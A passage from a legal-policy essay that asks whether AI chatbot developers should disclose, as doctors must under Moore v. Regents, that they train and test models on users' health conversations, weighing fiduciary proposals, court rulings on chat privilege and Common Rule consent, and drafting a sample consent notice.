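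Senator Gonzalez introduced the current bill on 23 January 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *New York privacy act* (2025). Its official caption emphasises disclosure. Companies would have to reveal how they de-identify personal information and let consumers obtain the names of everyone who receives it. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S03044* records that a committee approved the bill in May 2025, but it did not become law that year. BillTrack50 lists its last action as a return to the Internet and Technology Committee on 7 January 2026. It too will lapse if it doesn't pass by the end of 2026, when the current session ends.

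### Could a company train on conversations?

Of these proposals, only Genasci Smith and colleagues' gives a specific rule for training. Balkin's essays predate ChatGPT and focus on advertising and manipulation. Solove and Erickson do not address training, and neither does the abstract of Marks's article. The table therefore gives the likely answer under the other proposals, marked as an inference. It also includes *Moore* for comparison.

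| Rule or proposal | Who owes the duty | Trigger | Training and testing on conversations | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moore* (1990) | The treating doctor | A research or financial interest when asking for consent to a procedure | Research on tissue allowed after disclosure | Yes |
| Solove, on TeachPrivacy | Companies and other powerful bodies that hold personal data | Trust and unequal power | Inference: allowed if disclosed and not against users' interests | No |
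| Balkin | Digital companies that collect and use personal data | Users' dependence and vulnerability | Inference: allowed unless it harms or manipulates users | No |
| Richards and Hartzog | Companies that collect personal data | Invited trust, control and exposure | Inference: allowed unless it conflicts with users' best interests | No |
| Data Care Act | Online service providers | Collecting data linkable to a user | Inference: allowed unless the provider gains at users' expense | No |
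| New York Privacy Act, earlier version in the memo | Firms that control the processing of personal data | Processing consumers' data | Inference: allowed with opt-in consent | No, because loyalty applies too |
| Marks | The deployer | Marketing, design, self-presentation and reliance | Inference: allowed only with real authorisation | No |
| Genasci Smith and colleagues | Developers and deployers of agents | Authority that the user delegates | Training needs informed consent. Inference: so does testing | No |
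| Erickson | Firms that design and deploy conversational systems | Design as a human-like adviser | Inference: allowed unless it harms users | Sometimes |

The differences in the fourth column come mostly from two versions of loyalty. In the weaker version, a company may profit from users' information as long as it does not do so at their expense. Balkin and the sponsors of the Data Care Act take roughly this view. A developer that trained on the woman's transcript to make its next model better at reading lab reports would probably meet this standard.

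In the stricter version, a fiduciary may not use the information for its own purposes without consent, even if the use does no harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using information learned from a client, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. They would apply the same principle to agents, so a developer would need informed consent for any use beyond carrying out the user's instructions, such as advertising or model training. They don't mention evaluation by name, but replaying old conversations to test a new model doesn't carry out the user's instructions either.

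This stricter version would remove Justice Mosk's first objection to the remedy in *Moore*, that patients could rarely prove the doctor's silence had harmed them. If the developer of a user's agent trained on her data without consent, she could establish a breach without showing harm, although a court might still award her very little.

Richards and Hartzog's duty lies between the two versions. A company would have to act in users' best interests, which will often be unclear. Richards and Hartzog draw on Shoshana Zuboff's history of Google, whose engineers first used search records to improve the search engine and later used them to sell targeted advertising. The first use mainly served the people who were searching, while the second treated them as raw material for a service to advertisers. Training a chatbot to explain blood tests better looks like the first use, and choosing advertisements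 based on a user's health worries looks like the second. Storing conversations also creates a risk, because Google already held the records when its plans changed, and a developer that keeps conversations for five years could change its plans too.

Some projects would breach almost any of these duties. Erickson would not let a company make its chatbot more engaging at the expense of users' mental health, and Marks would prohibit exploiting users' emotional reliance. Either rule would forbid a developer from building a model to keep anxious people chatting, even if it told them its purpose in advance.

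The kind of test matters too. In the essay on social media, Balkin discusses Facebook's attempt to change the moods of 700,000 users without their knowledge. He points out that companies are not subject to the rules that protect people in university research, but that as information fiduciaries they would have to minimise harm and avoid manipulation. These duties would affect a developer that gave some users a more flattering model to see how they reacted. Replaying old conversations privately, as OpenAI did, cannot change how the original users feel, so it would be easier to justify under Balkin's approach.

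De-identification could take some conversations outside the Data Care Act, since the bill covers only data that someone could reasonably link to a user or device. A developer could argue that a transcript without the woman's name is no longer covered. She could reply that her town, clinic and family history still identify her. The strict rule for agents, as described, has no such limit. It covers all data that a developer acquires while an agent acts for a user, and every later use of that data.

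### What loyalty adds to disclosure

A duty of loyalty could prohibit a use of data that the rule in *Moore* would allow after disclosure. Proponents mostly want this stronger rule because they doubt that users can protect themselves even when they know the facts. Balkin calls it a "fantasy" to rely on informed consumer choice to control social media companies. He argues that people cannot judge the risk of revealing one detail because its value depends on what a company later combines it with. Their choices also expose others, since a company that learns about one person can draw conclusions about similar people. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms.

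These arguments apply to chatbots unevenly. A person who reads "we may train our next model on this conversation" can understand the main point without predicting every way her data might be combined. She would find it much harder to judge how an agent chose a hotel from options it never showed her. Finding an alternative is difficult in both cases, because all the large US developers appear to train on consumer chats by default, although most let users opt out.

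Richards and Hartzog distinguish two forms of loyalty, and their rule departs from the one usually expected of doctors. Doctors, lawyers and financial managers advise people who can say what they want, and then follow their instructions, even unwise ones. A trustee for an orphaned teenager, by contrast, may invest the money in education even if the teenager wants sports cars. Richards and Hartzog think technology companies should be more like the trustee, because most users know little about the technology and have little power. In an earlier summary of the article on Oxford Law Blogs (2020), they say this would relieve people of the work of managing their own privacy.

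A duty of this kind could prevent a company from relying on an agreement that users gave without thinking, but it also takes some decisions away from people who did think about them. A patient with a rare disease may want a developer to train on her conversations so that other patients get better answers, even if her own privacy suffers. The court in *Moore* left such choices to patients. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty*, a later article by Richards, Hartzog and Francis, offers a model state law and deals separately with choice, consent and waiver. Legislators who wanted to protect the patient's choice could also use the presumptions that Richards and Hartzog proposed in 2021. The law could treat certain uses of data as disloyal unless the company showed otherwise, and accept a specific, well-informed request from the patient as part of the company's evidence.

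Balkin's duties, including loyalty, also apply whatever a company's privacy policy says, so a company cannot remove them by rewriting the policy. An information fiduciary that had promised not to train on conversations about connected medical records, as OpenAI once did, would have to consider whether dropping the promise went against the interests of people who had relied on it.

The weaker version of loyalty, however, requires less than *Moore* in one respect. Under *Moore*, a doctor must disclose a significant research interest even if the recommended operation was right for the patient, whereas a company that only has to avoid harming its users could train on their conversations without telling them, as long as this did them no harm. In 2014 Balkin wrote only that loyalty and care "might" require a company to disclose how it uses personal information, and he suggested that duties of candour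 could differ for companies that depend on trade secrets.

Others fill this gap with an explicit duty to disclose. Solove says that fiduciaries must be open about their conflicts of interest. Erickson would ask whether a reasonable person would think the system compromised by its owner's finances, politics or other interests, a test close to the one for material facts in medicine. If so, the company would have to disclose the conflict, remove it or, in serious cases, have the system refuse to answer. One of Erickson's examples is a chatbot that gives advice on small-business loans while its owner takes money from payday lenders.

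The rule described in the memo on the New York bill comes closest to *Moore*, because the company would have to make disclosures before asking for consent. But *Moore* requires a doctor to disclose what the doctor may gain, while the New York rule covers what the consumer may lose. The woman with the lab report would want to know both that the developer expects her conversation to improve a product it sells and that a stranger may read it.

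## Is an AI developer enough like a doctor to owe the duty?

The information-fiduciary proposals start from a comparison with doctors, as would a disclosure rule modelled on *Moore*. Part of the comparison works well for a company that runs its own consumer chatbot. Like David Golde, the doctor in *Moore*, the company answers questions about people's health while collecting material that it already plans to reuse. But the California court required Golde to disclose his research interest because it might have influenced his medical advice, and there is little evidence that an interest in training data influences what a chatbot tells people.

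### Which party in Moore does the developer resemble?

Golde both recommended procedures to Moore and collected the resulting tissue. Genetics Institute and Sandoz, the companies that paid for access to the research, did neither, and the court placed the duty to disclose on Golde alone.

When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, one company has both of Golde's roles. The company that explains the woman's lab report also stores it and may train on it unless she opts out. A chat combines the roles more closely than a medical visit does, because the message in which she describes her symptoms is also the text the developer can reuse, whereas Golde could have examined Moore without keeping a sample.

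The comparison changes when a clinic offers its patients a chatbot that runs on another company's model. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February and has since been replaced, did not cover people who used an app built on Claude. Anthropic referred them to the app provider's own policy. The clinic would be inviting the patient's trust, as Golde did. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) argues that only the firm deploying a system owes fiduciary duties to the end user today, while the developer owes duties to its shareholders and perhaps to the firms that buy from it.

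ZwillGen, a law firm, suggests that the law could extend such duties to developers because they control a system's core behaviour. It cites as precedent the federal law on employee benefits that Genasci Smith and colleagues used as a model. Under that law, a company that controls a pension plan's assets, or gives investment advice for a fee, owes duties to the plan's members even if it has no contract with them.

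Whether the developer behind the clinic's chatbot resembles the drug companies depends mostly on its contract. If the clinic gets a lower price for letting the developer train on patients' chats, the developer is buying access to the material, as Genetics Institute did. If the contract forbids training, there may be no secondary use to disclose. Either way, the developer is in one respect closer to the patient than any drug company was to Moore, because its model writes the advice.

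| Feature | Golde | The drug companies in *Moore* | Developer with its own chatbot | Developer behind a clinic's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals directly with the person | Yes | No | Yes | No, the clinic does |
| Shapes the advice | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, together with the clinic |
| Obtains the material | Collects it | Buy access to it | Collects it | Only if the contract allows |
| Plans the reuse in advance | Yes, before the operation | Yes | Yes, training is usually the default | Depends on the contract |
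| Holds a professional licence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Duty under the reasoning in *Moore* | Yes | Only through Golde | Arguable | Only through the clinic, if at all |

### Does the interest in data change the answers?

A developer would create the danger that worried the court in *Moore* if it designed its chatbot to draw out more text than the user's question required.

Follow-up questions are the obvious place to look. If the chatbot asks the woman how long she has been tired and which medicines she takes, her answers help it interpret her results and also make the transcript more useful for training. That is harmless unless the developer makes the chatbot ask more than it needs to. Comparing her conversation with those from business accounts, which developers don't train on by default, might not reveal unnecessary questions, since the same model may serve both. The developer's training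 objectives and internal instructions would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The surveys by King's team and Christakis could not have detected unnecessary questions, because they compared policies and screens.

Feedback buttons leave clearer traces, because one rating can make a whole conversation available for training. The button mainly serves the developer, since a thumbs-up does not improve the explanation the woman has just received. It cannot distort that explanation either, so any effect comes later, through training. Training on ratings rewards replies that people like, and people may prefer reassurance about a blood test to an accurate warning.

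A chatbot's memory benefits both the user and the developer. A chatbot with access to last month's results can explain this month's better, and the developer gets a longer record of one person's health. Gemini users who refuse training lose their saved chats, which discourages refusal but doesn't change what Gemini tells them about a blood test.

OpenAI's invitation to connect medical records is the closest parallel to Golde's recommendations, because it asks the user to take a step that yields new material. OpenAI used to promise not to train on conversations that used the records, so it had no training interest in whether people accepted. It changed that rule in November 2026 and now stands to gain training material when they do. In *Moore*, Golde had to disclose that kind of interest without being asked.

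Product experiments, in which a company gives different versions to different users, could change the advice users receive. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to use aggregated or de-identified data to study user behaviour and analyse how effective its services were. That wording could cover such comparisons, but it isn't evidence that any took place. If a developer gave some users a more reassuring model to see whether they stayed longer, its interest would directly affect what they heard about their health, and the reasoning in *Moore* would apply in full.

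None of these examples shows that an interest in data has made any chatbot's medical explanations worse. A user might not need to show that, because under *Moore* it is enough that an interest *may* affect judgment, unless it is trivial. Developers can also find out whether their interest has an effect more easily than Golde, who could not reliably inspect his own motives. A developer can measure how many questions its chatbot asks before and after a change in training, and whether users' extra answers led to better explanations. If it wanted to argue that its interest was trivial, it could publish the results.

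If the results showed that the developer's interest affected only what happened to the conversation afterwards, the main reason for the rule in *Moore* would not apply. Golde's fault was that he already had research plans when he recommended the operation. Developers also have their plans in advance, but plans that don't change the reply give the user no reason to distrust it.

She could answer that she was deciding whether to paste in the report, and that reuse is material to that decision even if the explanation is perfect. This argument fits the duty of confidentiality better than informed consent. *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, an LPE Project essay on Balkin's proposal, argues that professionals need information to do their jobs and fiduciary law makes sure they use it only for that. A doctor can break this rule without giving bad advice, and must get the patient's permission for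 a new use rather than just mention it. But the woman would first have to persuade a court that the developer had taken on a duty of confidentiality, and the developer would point to its terms.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known criticism of the fiduciary comparison is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen, legal scholars then at Columbia. They agreed with Balkin that dominant platforms cause harms that call for legal intervention, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right response. Scholars broadly accepted their critique, according to Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, and some advocates qualified their support for the proposal. In *Symposium*, a post that opened an online debate about the article, Khan and Pozen list three differences between Facebook and a doctor or lawyer. Each difference needs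 to be reconsidered for a paid chatbot that gives personal advice, because it is a different kind of business from Facebook.

#### Duties to shareholders

Unlike most doctors and lawyers, directors of publicly traded companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. Khan and Pozen argued that what is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, because only advertisers pay Facebook. A less addictive site with more privacy would earn less.

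A chatbot company that loses a subscriber's trust loses her fee, which brings their interests closer together. A conflict remains, because the company also gets her conversations if training is on by default, and OpenAI's cheaper paid plan carries advertisements. But a duty to disclose is much less demanding than a duty to put users first in every decision. The company would mainly lose the conversations of people who opt out once they understand how their conversations are used.

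Khan and Pozen considered several ways to reconcile the two sets of duties. They thought companies would most likely limit their duties to users whenever those duties seriously threatened profits, which would leave the duties with little content. Tuch replies that they confused companies with their directors. Under the law of Delaware, where the large technology companies incorporate, directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, but the corporation itself owes shareholders none. Balkin's duties would bind the corporation, not its directors, so neither would owe conflicting fiduciary duties. Corporate law would also require directors to make the company comply with its duties to users. Tuch points out that BlackRock, a Delaware corporation that managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, already owes them fiduciary duties while its directors owe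 loyalty to shareholders.

This is a good answer to the legal objection, particularly for a disclosure rule, which a board could treat like any other consumer law. Developers would still face commercial pressure to write the notice as vaguely as the law allows.

Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook's incentives were so strong that they might be "an insuperable obstacle to a fiduciary relationship". Tuch answers that fiduciary protection is often necessary because of the temptation to profit at another person's expense. *Moore* supports him, since the court treated Golde's shares and consulting contract as reasons to require disclosure. Companies that now fall short of fiduciary standards would have to change their practices, and Tuch agrees that a very strict duty might cut off some of their income.

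Tuch claims only to show that these two objections don't defeat the information-fiduciary model, not that the model is good policy. He also thinks financial conglomerates are a better comparison for social media companies than doctors are. The same could be true for chatbot developers, because asset managers and OpenAI are both large corporations that serve many people through standard products.

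#### Individual expertise

Doctors and lawyers perform specialised tasks and make judgments about individual cases, whereas Facebook provides access to a communications network. Chatbots largely resemble doctors and lawyers in this respect. A chatbot that interprets a woman's blood test in light of her symptoms does part of a doctor's work, even though it cannot examine her.

Khan and Pozen connected the point about expertise to data. A doctor has to collect some sensitive information to treat a patient, but people do not need to give Facebook large amounts of personal data to use a social network. They called that data "the price Facebook has chosen to set". A chatbot, like a doctor, needs to see a lab report to explain it, but business accounts show that the developer does not need to train on the report afterwards. The developer therefore resembles a doctor when it collects the woman's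 information and resembles Facebook when it reuses it.

#### Users who do not understand the terms

Khan and Pozen wrote that in traditional fiduciary relationships, the person who relies on the fiduciary understands and approves the main terms. They cited surveys suggesting that more than two-thirds of Facebook users did not know the company collected data to classify their interests and traits, and that an overwhelming majority did not want personalised advertisements. They concluded that informed consent arguably breaks down under such conditions.

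Chatbot users may be just as poorly informed, but patients' ignorance was a reason for the medical rule in *Cobbs*, and Moore did not understand his arrangement with Golde. The objection is stronger against a full fiduciary model, which would have to define a relationship that most users have never thought about. A developer with only a duty to disclose training would have to convey one main fact, and experiments could test whether users would understand it.

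### How close does the comparison have to be?

Haupt, who responded to Khan and Pozen in 2020, explains that people turn to the fiduciary idea where public law is absent or fails, which has extended it well beyond its traditional setting in private law. Balkin's proposal depends on an analogy with professionals, but an analogy adopted to fill a gap in the law does not need to match in every detail. Nearly every difference between doctors and developers would matter if courts wanted to impose all of a doctor's duties on developers, but many would be irrelevant if courts wanted only the rule that a person who advises you must reveal plans to reuse what you hand over.

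The law also treats doctors as fiduciaries less fully than the comparison suggests. In a 2021 draft, *Fiduciary Status and Professional Identity*, Zubrzycki found that American courts often call doctors fiduciaries but seldom attach consequences to the label. Courts in three states have said that doctors are not fiduciaries. In ten others, courts say that doctors are or may be fiduciaries but do not let patients sue them for breach of fiduciary duty. Illinois has long called the relationship fiduciary, but a bankruptcy court there could find no reported Illinois decision in which a patient had won such a claim. Zubrzycki draws on Mehlman's collection of cases but is less confident than he is about what they establish.

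Even informed consent requires less disclosure than the language of trust implies. Doctors ordinarily do not have to disclose their medical errors or their inexperience with a procedure. Zubrzycki describes the case law applying *Moore* as limited, though widely discussed. Developers could fairly say that the law requires little of doctors. Users could reply that the same evidence, along with the narrow meaning of "fiduciary" in *Moore*, shows that a duty to disclose does not depend on full fiduciary status.

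Khan and Pozen also worried that a fiduciary framework would "cannibalize rather than complement" reforms aimed at Facebook's business model and market dominance, which they thought caused much of the harm. Even a narrow disclosure duty for chatbots could have the same effect if legislators accepted a clear notice as a substitute for limits on storage or advertising.

### Bodies, rare cells and other people

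Moore gave up parts of his body, whereas a user who pastes her lab report into a chat still has it. This difference weakens an argument from informed consent, which began with the right to decide what happens to one's own body. It matters less for confidentiality, which has always covered what patients say. A doctor who repeats what a patient told him about her drinking breaks that duty.

Moore's cells were unusual and valuable, whereas one chat among millions is worth almost nothing alone, so no developer has a reason to steer any one user towards saying more. But developers decide how a chatbot behaves for all its users, and their interest in the whole collection of chats is large. Golde's interest could distort one patient's treatment, perhaps severely, while a developer's is more likely to affect millions of conversations slightly, which is harder for any one user to notice. A developer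 could argue that its interest in a single user is too trivial to disclose, but a court that looked only at the value of one transcript would miss this wider effect.

Chats also contain information about other people, such as the sister whose symptoms the woman mentions. A doctor taking a family history would hear the same things but would normally keep them in the patient's record, whereas a developer may train on them. In 2025 Anthropic used a separate notice on model training to explain when it processes the data of people who do not use its services, and the sister would have no reason to look for that notice. The rule in *Moore* does not cover the sister, because Golde owed his duty to his patient. Removing identifying details before training would help her more than any disclosure.

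A better argument for developers is that safety evaluation benefits the public. OpenAI replays old conversations to look for misbehaviour that could harm future users, and it could not easily have invented those conversations. If many people opted out after reading a notice, the remaining conversations might no longer represent how people use the product. But the justices in *Moore* valued medical progress too, and they still required disclosure. The public benefit is a reason to let developers reuse conversations without asking each user to opt in, and it may justify a separate setting for testing. It is a poor reason for not telling users, particularly since OpenAI did its replay study without conversations from users who had opted out.

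Safety screening has a more direct medical parallel. Therapy is strictly confidential, but as Robbins notes in *Against an AI Privilege*, therapists have limited duties to warn of imminent harm. That exception supports checking conversations for threats, but not using the flagged conversations to train a commercial model.

### No licence, and terms that disclaim advice

A medical board can take away a doctor's licence, but AI developers answer to no comparable body. ZwillGen considers this gap more serious for the duty of loyalty than for the duty of care. Tests can show whether an AI system gives competent answers, but a system can work as intended and still favour its makers over the user. Zubrzycki adds that fiduciary status can help doctors resist an employer, because they can say that a policy conflicts with their duty to the patient. An engineer who objects to a plan for reusing health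 chats has no such professional standing. Developers would therefore need outside enforcement, but these differences are not reasons to exempt them from disclosure, because a company that no professional body supervises needs other checks more than a doctor does.

Terms of service present a harder problem, because they let a developer deny that it has taken on an adviser's role. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled on such terms in a criminal case, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner was a financial executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he received a subpoena, he used Claude, unprompted by his lawyers, to work out his possible defences, and later gave them the results. FBI agents searching his home found about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege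 protected the documents, which would have kept them from the prosecutors.

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that at least two of these three elements were missing, and probably all of them:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Quoting Robbins, Rakoff wrote that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline. "No such relationship exists, or could exist", he added, between a user and a platform like Claude.
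- The exchanges were not confidential. Users agree to a privacy policy under which Anthropic collects their inputs and Claude's outputs, trains on them and may disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff also cited a January ruling in a copyright case against OpenAI, in which another court found that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily gave the company.
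- Heppner did not use Claude to get legal advice. Rakoff thought this point was closer, but noted that when the government asked Claude whether it could give such advice, the reply was "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations".

Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers or their agents prepare for litigation, because Heppner had acted on his own.

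The ruling counts against the doctor comparison, but its holding is narrower than its language suggests. Rakoff was deciding whether prosecutors could read some documents, not whether Anthropic owed Heppner a duty to explain how it would use them. His statement that no fiduciary relationship could exist concerned the platform. Software cannot be a fiduciary, but the proposals would place the duty on the company, which is a legal person and can owe duties. His evidence for the disclaimer was also thin, since it came from an answer Claude gave the government rather than from anything he found Heppner had seen.

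Rakoff read the privacy policy too broadly. The February 2025 version he cited allowed Anthropic to train on users' inputs and outputs only if its systems had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported it (for example by rating a reply), or the user had opted in. He did not find that any of these applied to Heppner. Anthropic made training the default only later that year. The law firm Cahill observes in a client note, *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool*, that Rakoff did not address whether opting out of training would make a conversation more confidential.

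Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, agree with the result but object to the reasoning about confidentiality. They would have based the ruling only on the finding that Claude is not a lawyer, since Heppner would have had no privilege if he had consulted a knowledgeable friend. They argue that terms like Anthropic's are common in ordinary office software, and that courts in earlier cases had looked at what users reasonably expected. They cite a 2024 federal appeals court decision that Google's terms did not end a defendant's expectation of privacy from the government in his emails. In their view, confidentiality should not depend on terms "that few users read and no user negotiates".

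Under *Moore*, a user's acceptance of such terms would not by itself count as disclosure, since Moore had also signed a consent form. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued in August that all of a user's privacy claims failed because she had "consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". Under a disclosure duty, the question would be whether the company told her the material facts before she typed, rather than whether she accepted the document.

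### Should conversations with AI have a privilege of their own?

Other courts have been more protective than Rakoff. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also in February 2026, a federal court in Michigan protected the AI exchanges of a litigant who had no lawyer. The court reasoned that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", as quoted in Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, so using one does not disclose anything to an opponent. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* reports a similar view in a third case, *Morgan v. V2X*. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's approach, which treats the chatbot more like someone the user is talking to.

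A disclosure duty fits whether the chatbot is seen as a tool or as something more like a person, because the duty would apply to the company that runs the chatbot and keeps the text. Neither description settles who owes what to the woman with the lab report. If the chatbot is a tool, her use of it may stay private in court, but a tool cannot owe her loyalty. If it is more like a person she confides in, their relationship looks closer to that of doctor and patient, but she may lose privacy by confiding.

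In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive noted that society gives extra protection to what people tell doctors and lawyers, and wrote that "the same level of protection needs to apply to conversations with AI" (Altman, 2025). He said OpenAI was urging policymakers to adopt this, with exceptions for serious risks such as threats to someone's life. The post does not mention that OpenAI trains on such conversations by default. His view of what the law should be does not make OpenAI a fiduciary. But a company that wants its users' conversations protected like those with a doctor has weak grounds to object when users expect it to be as open as a doctor about other uses of what they say.

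Courts have not given OpenAI that protection. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ordered the release of chat logs involving an 18-year-old who had killed eight people in British Columbia. OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep the logs secret in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the provincial government. A developer that promised to keep conversations as private as medical records might be unable to keep that promise in court, so a full disclosure would have to mention this.

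Robbins opposes an AI privilege partly because it could hide developers' conduct from courts and regulators. He also argues that "the law protects relationships, not functionalities", so a chatbot that does what a therapist does is not owed a therapist's privilege. That argument is persuasive about privilege, which withholds evidence from everyone else, but it has less force against a duty of disclosure, which gives information to the person most affected and withholds none from the courts.

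Robbins would regulate secondary use without creating a privilege. He recommends short default storage periods, plain-language notices, training on sensitive conversations only if the user opts in, and independent audits to check that companies keep their promises. The opt-in rule would protect the woman with the lab report more than *Moore* does, because her conversation would stay out of training unless she agreed to its use. A legislature could adopt the rule because health conversations are sensitive, without deciding whether OpenAI resembles a doctor.

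## What would a medical-style disclosure tell a chatbot user?

The court in *Moore* required doctors to disclose their research interests but did not draft the disclosure. The Common Rule, the policy on human-subjects research that US federal departments share, is a better source for the wording. It covers research that those departments conduct or support, so it does not bind a company that funds its own work. A developer could still borrow from it, because it has detailed requirements for reusing information and tissue that people provided for another purpose.

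### What researchers must tell people

The federal consent rules in *45 CFR 46.116* (2019) require researchers to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, which is close to the test in *Canterbury*. Researchers must use language people understand and leave them time to think and ask questions. The consent form must open with the main reasons for and against taking part, and it may not make people give up legal rights or appear to do so.

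The researcher must then explain:

- the purpose of the research, how long it will last and what will happen
- foreseeable risks
- likely benefits to the person or to others
- alternative treatments, if there are any
- how far the researcher will keep identifying records confidential
- what compensation or treatment is available for injuries, if the risk is more than minimal
- whom to contact with questions
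- that people may refuse or leave at any time without losing benefits they are otherwise entitled to
- whether researchers might remove identifying details and then use the material in future studies without asking again

Where relevant, the researcher must also explain what happens when someone withdraws, and must say that the person's specimens may be used for commercial profit, even without identifying details, and whether the person will receive a share. Golde told Moore nothing about commercial profit. The federal rule requires this statement only for specimens, so a researcher who hopes to profit from someone's records, such as chat transcripts, need not disclose it. The Common Rule leaves stricter state laws in force, so a doctor in California must also comply with *Moore*, which covers economic interests of any kind.

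### Broad consent

Researchers often want to store material for studies that nobody has planned yet. For identifiable information or tissue, they can ask for broad consent, which is one agreement covering a described range of future research. They must still explain the risks, benefits, confidentiality and right to refuse, and must add:

- the types of research, in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect the consent to cover them
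- what material they might use, whether they might share it, and what kinds of institutions might study it
- how long they may store it and how long they may use it, either of which can be indefinite
- that people will not hear about particular studies, and might have refused some of them
- that people may not receive results that matter to their health
- whom to contact

The requirement to describe the types of research would have helped the Havasupai. Their form covered the causes of behavioural and medical disorders, which a reasonable reader would probably take to include schizophrenia but not ancient migration. OpenAI's phrase "Improve the model for everyone" is vaguer. Users might guess that it covers training, but few would guess that it covers replaying their conversations to an unreleased model.

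Ethics boards can sometimes waive consent, but not for someone who has refused a request for broad consent. Researchers who ask for it must therefore keep track of every refusal, which may be why some institutions don't ask. *Required Elements Of Informed Consent*, from the University of California, Irvine, states that the university will not implement broad consent. At OpenAI, a thumbs-up can release a conversation for reuse even if the user has opted out. If developers treated refusals the way ethics boards must, a thumbs-up could not override an opt-out unless the button came with its own request for consent.

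### When researchers do not have to ask

Much reuse in medicine falls outside these requirements because the Common Rule protects only "human subjects". According to the University of North Carolina's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, a person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information or tissue by interacting with them and then studies it, or if the researcher uses identifiable private information about them. A scientist who receives old lab results without names from a hospital does neither, and can study them without asking anybody.

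Researchers who start from named records often need no consent either. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* reproduces the exemptions, one of which lets researchers use identifiable records without consent if their notes don't readily reveal who the patients are and they don't contact the patients or try to re-identify them. Another exemption covers some health information that federal medical-privacy rules already protect. SACHRP, a government advisory committee, discusses it in *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4) the "HIPAA Exemption"*. Ethics boards can also waive consent for a study that poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and would not harm people's rights or welfare.

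ACRP's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Changes to Common Rule* (2016), from an association of clinical researchers, describes a federal proposal for a stricter rule, which would have extended the definition of a human subject to de-identified specimens. The agencies left this out of the final rule. Even under the proposal, de-identified records would have stayed outside the rules, because the definition of identifiable private information would not have changed.

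A developer can therefore argue that a hospital would not have to ask the woman either, once it had removed her name from the lab report. That is a fair point about a table of blood values, but the developer obtained the conversation differently. Its own chatbot asked her questions, and the developer planned from the start to reuse the answers. That looks like obtaining information through interaction, which the definition covers whether or not her name is still attached. The court in *Moore* similarly distinguished doctors who already have research plans from doctors who don't.

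Her conversation would also be much harder to de-identify than her blood values. Christakis compares a search for "symptoms headache nausea" with an invented chatbot message. The user has had the symptoms for three weeks, is terrified, hasn't told his wife because her mother has just received a diagnosis, and can't afford a specialist until next month. These details contain no name or identifying number for a filter to find, but his wife would recognise him from them immediately. A developer could delete them all, but they make the message useful for teaching a model to answer worried people well.

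A conversation can still identify a user after her account details are removed. Anthropic "de-links" rated conversations from the user's ID before using them but keeps the entire conversation. That might still satisfy the Common Rule's exemption, which requires only that nobody can *readily* work out who the person is. A notice modelled on medical consent should tell the user that removing her name may not make her anonymous.

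### From the elements to a notice

For the woman with the lab report, the material is the whole conversation, including what she wrote about her worries, because developers train on entire conversations.

Broad consent must state how long data may be stored and how long it may be used, and for a chatbot these periods differ. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a five-year limit for de-identified chats in its training pipelines, but a model trained on those chats could stay in service for longer. Turning training off later does not remove the chats from that model. Researchers must tell volunteers in advance about such limits on withdrawal.

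She would also want to know who might read the conversation. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that authorised staff may open chats to provide support, to handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used". This is a warning, not the disclosure *Moore* requires of doctors, who could not meet that duty by advising patients to withhold their symptoms. Christakis objects that such warnings shift responsibility onto users while the product keeps encouraging them to confide.

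The right to refuse without penalty is harder to apply. Google could say that it offers saved chats in exchange for training data, and that users aren't entitled to them. Still, a Gemini user who has to give up last week's health conversation to avoid training loses something by refusing, which a research volunteer would not.

A developer that trained and tested on conversations could put these elements into about 150 words:

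> We will answer your question whatever you choose below.
>
> We would also like to keep this conversation, including anything you paste or upload, and use it to train and test future models. We sell those models, and you will not get a share of the money.
>
> We remove names and contact details first, but other details could still identify you or people you mention. Our staff and contractors may read the conversation. A model could, very rarely, repeat part of it. We keep it for up to five years.
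>
> If you say no, you keep your chat history and every feature. You can change your mind at any time, and we will then delete our copy. We cannot take it out of a model that we have already trained.
>
> Whatever you choose, we check conversations for abuse and may read those that our software flags.
>
> Questions? Write to our privacy team.
>
> [Use my conversation] [Don't use it]

Some companies could not truthfully publish this disclosure today. Google could not promise that a Gemini user who refuses reuse of her conversations will keep her chat history, and OpenAI could not promise to delete a copy of a conversation that it has already separated from a user's account. Each would have to change its product or tell users about the worse terms.

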